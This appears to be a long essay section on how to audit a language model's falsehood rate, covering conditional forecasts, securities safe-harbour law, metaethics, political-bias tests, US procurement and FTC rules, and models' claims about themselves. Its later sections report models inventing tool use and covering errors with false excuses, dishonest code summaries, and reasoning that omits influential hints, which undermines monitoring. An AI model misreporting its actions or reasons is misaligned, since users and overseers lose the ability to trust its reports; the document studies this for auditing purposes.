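"If gas prices fall, electricity will be cheaper next winter" can be scored as an ordinary forecast only if gas prices do fall. Paleka and colleagues let a conditional question resolve to "None" when its condition is not met, much as a bet would be cancelled.

The alternative is to count a conditional forecast as true when its condition is never met. The ancient Greek logician Philo held that a conditional is false only when its condition is true and its consequence is false. Under that rule, "If gas becomes free, electricity will cost more" is true as long as gas never becomes free. A model could fill its answers with forecasts that have unlikely conditions and get credit for a true claim whenever the condition isn't met.

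Cancelling these forecasts is better, but it can leave out some of the most useful ones. Suppose a model outputs, "If you ignore that leak, the boiler will fail within a month." A sensible user repairs the leak, so the condition never occurs and the warning is never scored. Fluri and colleagues note a related problem, which their checks do not handle, with predictions that influence their own outcomes. The auditor can still compare the warning with a reference forecast, and can ask the model for related probabilities to check whether they are consistent.

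A counterfactual starts from a condition already known not to have occurred, as in "If you had installed a heat pump last year, your bills would have been lower." Evidence can sometimes still test such a claim. The auditor may have the household's gas bills, last year's tariffs and measurements from similar houses with heat pumps. If every reasonable calculation from these shows a saving, the auditor can treat the claim as checkable and publish the method.

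For other counterfactuals, there is nothing comparable to measure. Nobody can observe a Britain that built twenty more nuclear power stations in the 1990s, and economists could defend very different estimates of what its electricity would cost today. A confident estimate remains an unsettled claim however long the auditor waits, so the overconfidence rule applies.

### The safe harbour in US securities law

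Investors want to know what companies expect, but companies would publish fewer forecasts if shareholders could sue over every missed target. Since 1995, *§ 78u–5* of the U.S. Code has given companies a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which they cannot be held liable for a forward-looking statement in a private lawsuit under the federal securities exchange law. It covers statements such as revenue projections, plans for future operations and the assumptions behind them.

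A company avoids liability for a forward-looking statement if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" that name important factors that could change the result. It also avoids liability if the statement was immaterial, or if the plaintiff fails to prove that the person responsible actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

Cooley's *Important 9th Circuit Private Securities Litigation Reform Act Case Decided Today* describes a 2010 case in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, confirmed that these are alternatives, so what the speaker knew doesn't matter if the cautionary language is good enough.

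The safe harbour does not cover forecasts in formal financial statements or those made in connection with an initial public offering, when a company first sells shares to the public. For three years after certain convictions or fraud rulings, a company also loses protection for statements about its business.

The safe harbour also does not cover present facts presented as forecasts, although courts disagree about which statements count as forecasts. In *Construction Laborers Pension Trust of Greater St. Louis v. Funko Inc* (Mendoza, 2026), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect a toy company's warning that it could end up with excess stock, because shareholders alleged that this had already happened. In a commentary, the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) objects that numerous courts have treated such risk warnings as forward-looking.

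An audit of a language model could borrow part of the first condition by requiring the model to mark a forecast as a forecast and name the specific things that could make it wrong. "Electricity will probably be cheaper next winter, unless gas prices rise or the government ends its subsidy" would qualify, but "Predictions are uncertain" is too vague. A qualifying forecast would not count as a falsehood merely because it turned out to be wrong. The auditor would still include it in the Brier score, because the exemption doesn't make the forecast accurate.

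The rule that cautionary language alone is enough should not carry over to language models, because a model can easily attach a well-written list of risks to any forecast, including one that the available evidence clearly contradicts. An auditor should therefore also require the stated confidence to be reasonably close to a reference forecast. The test of actual knowledge also transfers badly because it depends on what a model believes, so the negligence standard fits better.

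The statute also imposes no duty to update a forward-looking statement. This rule suits an answer a model gave last month, because an auditor should judge that answer by what was known then. But if the user asks again after gas prices have doubled, the reply is a new forecast, and repeating the old probability may be negligent.

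## Value judgments and recommendations

Statement (d), "Cutting emissions matters more than saving money", can't be checked against electricity bills the way statement (c), the forecast about next winter, eventually will be. If two people accept the same figures but disagree about (d), whether one of them must be wrong is a question for metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what value judgments mean and what, if anything, could make them true. Where (d) belongs in the falsehood rate depends on the answer.

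### Whether statement (d) can be false

Moral realists hold that some value judgments are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so (d) is either true or false. They disagree about how to find out which. In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton ties moral rightness to what people would approve of if they had full information and counted everyone's interests equally. On that account, evidence about how climate damage and fuel bills affect people's lives is directly relevant to (d), though nobody could complete the calculation. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore held that goodness is a simple property that science cannot investigate. He wrote that "no relevant evidence whatever can be adduced" for claims about what is good in itself. An auditor who followed either philosopher would have to treat (d) as an unsettled claim.

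Expressivists hold that a value judgment expresses an attitude instead of describing something. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer compared "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" with "You stole that money" spoken in a tone of horror. The word "wrongly" shows how the speaker feels but adds nothing that could be true or false. Ayer accepted the awkward result that "Thrift is a virtue" and "Thrift is a vice" do not contradict each other, since neither states anything. On this view, (d) belongs in E with the other statements that cannot be true or false.

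Later expressivists wanted to keep more of ordinary moral talk. Allan Gibbard argued in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that to call an action rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it. Simon Blackburn tried to show in *Spreading the Word* (1984) that someone who starts from attitudes alone can still justifiably say "That's true" about a moral claim, a project he called quasi-realism. Quasi-realism complicates the audit because a quasi-realist who puts emissions first will call (d) true.

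J. L. Mackie's *Ethics* (1977) defends error theory. Mackie agreed with realists that moral judgments are meant to describe objective facts, but argued that no such facts exist. He pointed out that moral codes vary between societies, and argued that differences in ways of life explain this better than differences in how well each society perceives moral truth. He also argued that an objective value would be very strange, since merely knowing about it would have to give people a reason to act. Under error theory, every positive moral claim is false, including "Torture is wrong". The denial, "It is not the case that torture is wrong", is true, but only because nothing is right or wrong.

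If "matters more" in (d) means that it objectively matters more, Mackie's argument implies that both (d) and the opposite claim, that saving money matters more, are false. Suppose an auditor who accepts error theory scores 1,000 statements, of which 880 are true, 20 are ordinary factual errors and 100 are positive value judgments. The falsehood rate is 2.2% if the auditor leaves out the value judgments and 12% if the auditor counts them as false. The developer could reduce the rate from 12% to 2% by training the model to deny every value judgment it used to make, but few buyers would consider that an improvement.

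Relativists about truth give another answer. John MacFarlane argues in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014) that "Licorice is tasty" is true as assessed by someone who likes licorice and false as assessed by someone who doesn't, no matter who said it. Applying this view to (d) is a further step, but if (d) works the same way, a falsehood rate is incomplete without a statement of whose values the auditor used.

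The table shows how the bounds on the heat-pump answer's falsehood rate change when (d) moves and the other seven statements do not.

| View of (d) | Where (d) goes | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayer's expressivism | Not truth-apt | 50% | 83% |
| Realism, with no way to check | Unsettled | 43% | 86% |
| Error theory | False | 57% | 86% |
| Relativism, auditor puts emissions first | True | 43% | 71% |
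| Relativism, auditor puts money first | False | 57% | 86% |

Philosophers are divided on moral realism. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey, 62% accepted or leaned towards realism and 26% towards anti-realism. Only about 5% favoured error theory. The popularity of realism doesn't help an auditor much, because a realist who is sure that (d) has a truth value may not know how to determine it.

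### The Frege-Geach problem and minimal truth

Ayer's theory runs into trouble when a sentence mentions a value without endorsing it. Peter Geach set out the difficulty in "Assertion" (1965) and credited the underlying point to the logician Gottlob Frege, so it became the Frege-Geach problem. Geach's example was about tormenting a cat. The same problem arises with heat pumps:

1. If cutting emissions matters more than saving money, you should buy a heat pump.
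2. Cutting emissions matters more than saving money.
3. So you should buy a heat pump.

The argument is valid, meaning that nobody can consistently accept the first two lines and reject the third. But someone who cares only about money can accept line 1, so "cutting emissions matters more" doesn't express a preference for cutting emissions in that line. If the phrase's meaning in line 2 consists in expressing that preference, its meaning changes between the lines and the conclusion doesn't follow.

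Blackburn answered in 1984 that line 1 expresses an attitude towards a combination of attitudes. The speaker disapproves of putting emissions first without also favouring the heat pump. Mark van Roojen (1996) and others objected that someone with that combination does something the speaker disapproves of, which isn't the same as contradicting oneself.

Gibbard's more formal solution represents a judgment as a set of pairs, each combining a possible state of the world with a complete system of norms. An argument is valid if every pair that fits all the premises also fits the conclusion. This test classifies the heat-pump argument correctly. Critics such as Mark Schroeder, in *Being For* (2008), reply that the model assumes that two attitudes can be inconsistent in the way two beliefs can, which is what expressivists have to explain.

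An auditor can use Gibbard's pairs without settling that dispute. Once the norms are fixed, the rest of a judgment is about the world and may be open to evidence. An auditor can also assess whether an argument is valid without choosing between the theories. If a model reasons that emissions matter most to the user and that a heat pump would cut them most, but concludes that the user should keep the gas boiler, its reasoning is bad on every view described here.

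There is a quicker way to make value judgments true or false, which is to ask less of truth. Minimalists, such as Paul Horwich in *Truth* (1990), hold that all there is to know about truth is contained in sentences of this form:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

Substituting (d) gives: "Cutting emissions matters more than saving money" is true if and only if cutting emissions matters more than saving money. Many expressivists now accept this, so they can call value judgments true. But the sentence is no use as a scoring instruction, because the auditor would first have to decide whether cutting emissions matters more than saving money. The claim about snow is different because the auditor can check it by observation.

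Crispin Wright's *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) suggests a more useful test. Wright allows that moral sentences can be true in a thin sense, then asks whether disagreement about a subject must mean that someone has made a mistake, such as overlooking evidence or reasoning badly. If two annotators disagree about whether burning gas emits carbon dioxide, one of them has made a mistake, but if they disagree about (d), an auditor may find no mistake. A realist can reply that failing to see what matters is itself a mistake, so the test doesn't refute realism, though it does show when an auditor has nothing further to check.

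### Whether a certifier can stay neutral

A certifier can avoid ruling on pure value judgments by leaving them out of the rate, and the argument for doing so is strong, at least for (d). A realist can accept the exclusion because the auditor has no way to settle whether (d) is true, and Ayer would accept it because he held that such judgments are neither true nor false. An error theorist, who believes they are false, can still accept a rate that covers only checkable claims.

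Deciding which sentences belong with (d) is difficult. Some readers take "A human embryo is a person" as a biological claim and others as a moral one, often depending on their view of abortion. The certifier takes a side if it scores the sentence, but excluding it as a value judgment also rejects the view of those who consider it a plain fact.

In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $120, $190 or $340, depending on whether it used a discount rate of 2.5%, 2% or 1.5% to convert future harm into present money. The choice of rate depends partly on expected economic growth, which is an empirical matter, and partly on how much weight to give people not yet born. So "A tonne of carbon dioxide does $190 of damage" contains a value judgment, though it looks like a measurement. An auditor can check that the agency published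 the figure and that it follows from a 2% rate.

A certifier can therefore be neutral about whether (d) is true and still take a side on which sentences to classify with it. This limits what the certifier can promise, but it doesn't defeat the policy. Annotators are unreliable at separating fact from opinion even when politics isn't involved, so to keep the verdict from depending on a political judgment, the certifier could recruit annotators with opposing political views and issue a certificate only if the model passes under both groups' labels.

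Excluding value judgments also does not address the selective use of facts. A model could answer the boiler question with ten true statements about the cost and noise of heat pumps and none about their benefits, and still have a falsehood rate of zero.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Many words both describe and evaluate. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called the concepts behind such words "thick" and gave treachery, brutality and courage as examples. "Good" and "wrong" are thin because they convey little about the thing they apply to. Hilary Putnam used "cruel" in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) to argue that facts and values don't separate cleanly. A historian who calls an emperor cruel is describing the emperor's conduct and condemning it.

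Suppose a model writes, "The landlord was cruel to cut off the heating in January." R. M. Hare and other philosophers thought we could always separate such a judgment into a description and an attitude. An extractor like Claimify relies on the same idea when it removes "mind blowing" and keeps the rotation speed. Here it would drop "cruel" and keep the claim that the landlord cut off the heating in January.

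John McDowell, in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), doubted that this always works. Someone who neither shares nor understands the concern behind "cruel" might be unable to tell which new cases the word applies to. A surgeon causes pain but isn't cruel, while someone who ignores a frightened child may be. If no neutral description picks out all the cruel acts and only those, the extractor cannot replace "cruel" with one.

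Some uses of "cruel" are still plainly false. If the heating stayed on all winter and nobody suffered, it is false that the landlord was cruel to cut it off. An auditor can list the factual conditions that nearly everyone attaches to a thick word and score the claim as false when they clearly fail. For "cruel", one condition would be that someone suffered or was likely to. When the conditions hold, the auditor scores the factual part and puts the remaining judgment in E. This rule misses some errors, such as calling a painful but necessary operation cruel, but it doesn't require the auditor to decide how harsh a landlord may be.

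The same approach works for milder words. VERIFY's phrase "a powerful GPU" would be false if the chip were slower than almost every other GPU on sale. For chips between that and the fastest, whether "powerful" is true depends on what the buyer wants to run.

### Taking a recommendation apart

Much of statement (e), "A heat pump is the best choice for you", can be checked, although it looks like a value judgment. Even Mackie, who denied that objective values exist, accepted that judgments against a fixed standard can be true or false. His examples in *Ethics* include grading apples and awarding prizes at sheepdog trials. A judge can be wrong about which dog best met the standard, even though nobody has to care about sheepdog trials. Once the user has said what the heating system is for, "best for you" can be true or false in the same way.

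A recommendation consists of factual premises, the user's goals, a weighting of those goals, and an inference from these to the recommended option.

| Part of statement (e) | What it covers | Can an auditor check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Factual premises | Heat demand, efficiency, tariffs, installation costs, emissions | Yes, given data about the house |
| The user's goals | For example, low costs and low emissions over 15 years | Yes, if the user stated them |
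| Value weighting | How much the user would pay to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide | Only whether the model used the user's weighting, not whether the weighting is right |
| Inference | Whether a heat pump beats the other options on those terms | Yes, by calculation |

A hypothetical household needs 12,000 kWh of heat a year and is choosing between a heat pump and a new gas boiler. A boiler that is 90% efficient would burn about 13,300 kWh of gas a year, which would cost £800 at 6p per kWh and emit 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A heat pump that delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity would use 4,000 kWh, which would cost £1,000 at 25p per kWh and emit 0.6 tonnes at power stations. After a subsidy, the heat pump costs £2,000 more to install, or £133 a year over 15 years.

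The heat pump therefore costs £333 more a year and saves 1.8 tonnes. If the user cares only about cost and emissions, it is the better choice when:

value of a tonne avoided × tonnes saved > extra cost

Here the break-even value is £333 / 1.8, or about £185 a tonne. Statement (e) is false for a user who wants the lowest bills and true for one who would pay £300 to avoid a tonne. If the user has mentioned no goals, (e) has no definite truth value yet, and the auditor should leave it out of the rate.

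A factual error can reverse the recommendation even when the user's values stay the same. Suppose the house is poorly suited to a heat pump and gets only 2.5 units of heat per unit of electricity. The extra cost rises to £533 a year and the saving falls to 1.68 tonnes, so the break-even value becomes about £317 a tonne. The user who would pay £300 should now choose the boiler. If the model overstated the efficiency and therefore recommended the heat pump, an extractor could list two false claims that come from one mistake. The auditor should decide beforehand whether to count a false conclusion separately from the false premise behind it.

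"Best" also implies a comparison with every reasonable option. The calculation covers only two, and a hybrid system or better insulation might be better than both. An auditor can check whether the comparison included the obvious alternatives.

Models can make their recommendations easier to audit by stating the weighting they assume, as in "If avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide is worth more than £185 to you, a heat pump is the better choice." The auditor then doesn't have to guess the weighting. An audit can already report how many of a model's recommendations name the goals they assume. Whether the user ought to value carbon at £185 a tonne is still a value judgment and stays in E.

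### What developers measure instead

A large share of what people ask language models is subjective. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Anthropic took 700,000 anonymised conversations with its model Claude from one week in February 2025. A language model classified 308,210 of them (44%) as calling for subjective judgment and not just facts. This figure counts conversations, not statements, so it doesn't measure how much of a model's output a truthfulness score would leave unscored. A subjective conversation can contain dozens of factual statements, and a request for code can end with a recommendation.

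Anthropic's researchers then identified 3,307 different values in Claude's replies. Most of the common values, such as helpfulness, professionalism and clarity, were about doing the job well. The replies strongly supported the user's values in 28% of the subjective conversations and strongly resisted them in 3%. The study describes the values in the replies but doesn't assess whether they are the right ones.

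Evaluations of political bias set a standard of equal treatment. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask the model to argue for the Democratic Party's approach to healthcare, and the other to argue for the Republican Party's. A grading model compares the two replies for depth, tone and willingness to help. It also records whether each reply acknowledges opposing views and whether the tested model refused.

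Claude Opus 4.1 treated both sides alike in 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. All of these models now have successors. The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models being tested, which is a reason for caution. However, Anthropic found that GPT-5 agreed with its grades 92% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other in only 85% of cases.

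OpenAI's evaluation, from October 2025, uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from a charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. A grading model looks for five faults in the answer:

- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
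- refusing without good reason

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than its earlier models, and that strongly charged liberal prompts led to the most bias in answers.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in everyday use showed signs of political bias. That is a share of all answers, including recipes and computer code, and OpenAI acknowledged that the figure is low partly because people rarely ask slanted political questions. The rate among political answers would be much more informative.

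Neither test measures truth. A model that invented one statistic for each side would be even-handed, but both answers would contain a falsehood. When the evidence favours one side, an accurate pair of answers should be uneven. For example, a model should handle a request to argue that burning gas emits carbon dioxide differently from a request to argue that it doesn't. Even-handedness scores are therefore most useful for questions like (d), where the falsehood rate is uninformative, and for catching the selective use of true facts. A certifier could publish an even-handedness score next to the falsehood rate, but shouldn't average the two.

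### The federal "unbiased AI principles"

US procurement policy makes a similar division. President Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" covers requests for facts or analysis, and "ideological neutrality" covers values. The second principle forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

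An agency can judge compliance with the first principle by comparing answers with evidence. Compliance with the second depends on where a value judgment came from and whether the developer disclosed it, so nobody has to decide whether the judgment is true. Vendors can comply by publishing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. However, the order rejects some values by name, describing "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as destructive.

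The Office of Management and Budget's memo on carrying out the order lets agencies ask for more than the minimum documents. They can ask how the system prompt handles questions where information is contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation". They can also request the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics, the kind of test Anthropic published. According to the memo, neutrality matters less for some tools, such as one that summarises cybersecurity incidents. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

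The order gives supporters a good example. An image model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers because, according to the order, its developer had put diversity ahead of accuracy. These changes were factual errors, and a buyer can reasonably want to know about design choices that cause such errors. An agency, like any customer, also has the right to decide what it buys.

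The order is less convincing in its list of ideas that distort AI output, which includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Both terms cover claims that researchers can test. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious CVs with randomly assigned names. CVs with distinctively white names received callbacks 9.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for those with distinctively Black names. A model's report of this result is a factual claim, but whether "systemic racism" describes the result fairly is partly a question of values. Treating the whole subject as ideology would therefore exclude a checkable claim from the truth-seeking test.

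Hickok (2026) instead criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Under the memo, agencies are expected to amend existing contracts only where practicable.

The rules are changing, and agencies now use different wording. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia commented on a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government. The "unbiased AI principles" were among the industry's main complaints (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause mostly drops the term, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately, and the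 models must acknowledge uncertainty.

The clause still involves value judgments. The government may run its own automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses. Contractors must also report within seven days any material change that significantly increases bias or makes answers less truthful. To do that, they need some measure of both, which again requires choosing a denominator.

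According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (the law firm Wiley, 2026), the clause takes effect on October 19, 2026. GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. On October 20, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent out templates that keep both original principles. Compliance is mandatory, but military departments can adapt the language to the risks of each purchase, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). A vendor may therefore face an explicit neutrality requirement in one federal contract and only a factuality requirement in another.

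### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

Procurement rules bind only companies that sell to the government. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy that would also cover companies that don't. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply an existing ban on deceptive business practices to AI companies. The FTC announced that both sitting commissioners voted to publish it, and the comment period ended on July 31. As of early December 2026 it still appears to be a proposal. A final statement would explain how the agency interprets the law but would not create a new one.

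The FTC reasons that AI companies lead consumers to expect the best answer current technology can give, so a company that secretly steers answers towards an ideological goal deceives its customers. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, explains that ordinary hallucinations generally don't raise the same concern, because they result from technical limits. The same false sentence could therefore be an innocent error or evidence of deception, depending on what the developer intended, but a falsehood rate counts it the same way in both cases.

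The FTC thinks users want succinctness, clarity and relevance as well as accuracy, and it accepts that someone may ask for fiction, according to a passage of its draft quoted in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. A company can also protect itself by telling users what its system aims for. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* describes disclosures that are clear, conspicuous and repeated, and Covington's summary adds that terms of service are not enough.

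The principle is sound, since someone who asks which boiler to buy would feel cheated to learn that the developer had secretly trained the model to favour one answer for the developer's own reasons. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has asked businesses and consumers for evidence that AI systems are being used for ideological ends. TechFreedom, a leading critic, accepts part of the argument, agreeing that product advice shaped by a hidden financial interest may be deceptive (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026, *Comments of TechFreedom*).

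The draft concedes in a footnote that the exact line of what constitutes bias "may be difficult to draw", but it counts forcing a system to serve one ideological objective above all others as bias. Szóka and colleagues object to extending the principle to politics. They argue that the FTC cannot police promises of accuracy without judging the content of the answers, which they believe the First Amendment forbids. In 2004 the agency's chairman declined to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" for much the same reason. Szóka and colleagues would limit such cases to claims that are easy to disprove, mainly about health.

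The line between verifiable and subjective claims is also hard to draw in Szóka and colleagues' own example, Fox's later slogan "Most watched. Most trusted." They treat the first half as verifiable and the second as purely subjective. "Most trusted" is subjective if it means most worthy of trust, but if it means trusted by the most people, a polling company can check it by asking viewers which channel they trust most.

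The technology and civil liberties campaign groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF question in their joint *Comments* (2026) whether a model has an accurate version to return to. Developers choose what a model reads and which answers human raters should prefer, so every stage of training involves judgment. The groups accept that individual facts in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, but see no clear way to apply the idea to a model's behaviour as a whole. A falsehood rate partly answers this objection by giving a definite figure for a fixed set of prompts and claims, but it does not measure which facts the model included.

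The groups also find the draft one-sided. Its examples of suppressed accuracy include correcting for "historical injustices" and pursuing "so-called 'equity'", which they argue marks one side of a political debate as disfavoured. A later commission could use the same power against a model's answers on vaccines or climate science, and the groups say they would oppose that too. A private certifier that publishes a list of value judgments faces the same temptation to favour its own side, but developers who reject its list can go to another certifier, while they have no alternative to the FTC.

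## Statements a model makes about itself

Unlike value judgments, most statements a model makes about itself are either true or false, but the evidence for them is seldom on the web. For example, a search engine can find today's subsidy rules but can't show whether the model looked them up, which is the claim in statement (f).

Evans and colleagues call statements a model makes about itself self-regarding. Examples include "I don't know", which is a claim about the system's own knowledge, and any answer to "Did you select that statement to convince me of anything?" For now, evaluators have only indirect evidence of whether these statements are true, such as whether a system acts as if it held the beliefs it states. Evans and colleagues expect this evidence to be insufficient in many cases, but they find that acceptable as long as users can tell when a statement is about the system itself.

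Users often can't tell whether a model is describing its own opinion or making a claim about the world. "I think the sun is bright today" is literally about the speaker's opinion, but most listeners would take it as information about the sun. If evaluators scored it as a statement about the model itself, a model could mislead people about the weather and still pass. Where users haven't learned to make this distinction, Evans and colleagues would score the sentence as a claim about the sun, unless the model has clearly disavowed that reading. An audit should score such sentences this way by default, because a certifier rarely knows what users have learned.

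### What could check each kind of self-claim

Only some of the statements a model makes about itself are hard to verify. The table groups self-claims by the evidence that could be used to check them, with examples from a conversation about boilers.

| Self-claim | Example | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Action in the session | "I checked today's subsidy rules" | The session log |
| Product fact | "My training data ends in March" | The developer's documentation |
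| Ability | "I can read a gas meter from a photo" | A test |
| Confidence | "I'm 80% sure" | Calibration over many such statements |
| Reason for an answer | "I chose the heat pump because your bills are high" | Asking again with lower bills |
| Promise | "I'll give prices in pounds from now on" | Later behaviour |
| Feeling or experience | "I enjoyed working on this" | No agreed test |

A model's statement of a product fact about itself counts as true if it matches the documentation. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it was trained to do so and not because it examined its own architecture. How the model came to make the claim matters in a study of introspection, but a falsehood rate depends only on whether the claim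 is true. Training cutoff dates can be harder to score because some developers publish both the date of the last training data and an earlier date up to which the model's knowledge is reliable. The auditor should decide in advance which date counts.

Testing an ability claim requires a task and a pass mark. Most people would accept the claim about gas meters if the model read 19 out of 20 correctly and reject it if the model read only five. Denials of ability need testing too, since "I can't search the web" is false when the product includes a working search tool.

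The same goes for claims about tendencies, such as "I never give dangerous advice". *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compared models' self-descriptions with separate measurements of their harmfulness. Models that became harmful through further training described themselves as more harmful, and their descriptions shifted back after corrective training. The pattern was strong in models trained on trivia and much less consistent in those trained on code. Self-descriptions can therefore be informative, but an auditor who has measured the behaviour doesn't need them.

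The auditor has to judge statements like "I'm 80% sure" as a group, as with forecasts. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which its model Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Stated confidence is best measured in a separate calibration score, not in the falsehood rate. If every "I'm 80% sure" counted as an unsettled claim, a developer could improve the upper bound by training the model never to express confidence.

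Evans and colleagues think that a broken promise is probably negligent unless something unexpected made it much harder to keep. To check whether a model keeps a promise to use pounds, an auditor needs test conversations with several turns, which most factuality benchmarks lack. The auditor can fail other promises immediately because the model has no way to keep them. One example is a promise to email the user when a subsidy changes, made in a product that can neither send email nor act after the conversation ends.

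### Invented actions

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. This version had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run code. When a tester asked for a large random prime number, the model gave a number that it claimed to have generated and tested in Python. The number was not prime, and when the tester objected, the model attributed the error to a copying mistake. In another conversation it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

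Transluce then used a second model to hold hundreds more conversations and found similar fabrications in other OpenAI models, more often in those trained to reason at length before answering. One possible cause was that OpenAI removed a model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, so when a user asked how the model had reached an answer, it had no record of that reasoning and made up a plausible explanation.

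The excuse about copying is worse than the original error because it makes the false answer harder to catch. Under a requirement that Evans and colleagues had proposed, a program would ask follow-up questions whenever a system gave a false answer, and the system would fail if it lied to conceal the mistake.

Later models do better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own test results, covers prompts that call for a tool the model doesn't have. Claude Mythos Preview invented nothing on 84.8% of them, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for Opus 4.5. It typically stated that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. It still invented something on about one prompt in seven, but these prompts make invention more likely, so the rate in ordinary use is presumably much lower.

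Coding agents also report on their own work, and users may rely on the report instead of reading the code. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, says that 4.6% of the model's code summaries were dishonest, down from 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The older Claude models often wrote a fake tool call followed by a fake result, as if a database had responded. An auditor who read only the conversation could mistake that text for evidence of a real lookup. The auditor therefore needs a log from the software that runs the tools rather than the model's text.

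Such a log refutes statement (f) because it contains no search. The statement would also be false if the log showed a search that returned only a page from 2023, because the model claimed to have checked today's rules. A missing entry proves that no search took place only if the log is complete, so the auditor should first run a few searches and confirm that they all appear.

Without the log, (f) would be unsettled, and the heat-pump answer's falsehood rate would lie between 33% and 83%. The log raises the lower bound to 50%.

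### Stated reasons

A log can show that a model recommended a heat pump, but not why. Researchers test stated reasons by changing the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. In a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was listed first. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models followed that pattern on new questions but gave other reasons in their explanations.

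Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) to test models that write out their reasoning before answering. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. When the hint suggested that the model had obtained the answer through unauthorised access, Claude mentioned it in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%.

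These results are a serious problem for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. They are weaker evidence about its falsehood rate, because failing to mention a hint is an omission. An explanation contains a false claim only if the model cites a reason that had no influence or denies one that did, so a model could leave out the real reason every time and still have a falsehood rate of zero.

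To score "I chose the heat pump because your bills are high", an auditor could halve the bills in the prompt and ask again 20 times. If the model recommends a heat pump every time, high bills probably weren't necessary for the recommendation, but they may have been sufficient. The user may also badly want to cut emissions, and if either reason is enough on its own, removing only one won't change the recommendation. The auditor therefore has to vary both. Each claim could take dozens of runs, so an audit can test a sample of claims but leaves the other stated reasons unsettled.

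### Whether models can observe their own processing

The auditor could skip the reruns if models reliably observed their own processing. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether they do by planting a known state in a model and asking the model about it. A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations for a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

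At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Anthropic's released models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) relays an argument that such detections should be taken seriously because the pattern for "dust" has no direct connection to the idea of an injection. The pattern could push the model to talk about dust, but could not so easily push it to report an injection.

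Even a successful reply may be only partly verifiable. With "constellations" injected, Opus 4.1 reported a sudden awareness of constellations and said that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly. The experiment confirms that the model detected something and identified it. Lindsey warns that any further details may be invented, so an auditor could not score the claim about vividness as true or false. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, just 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

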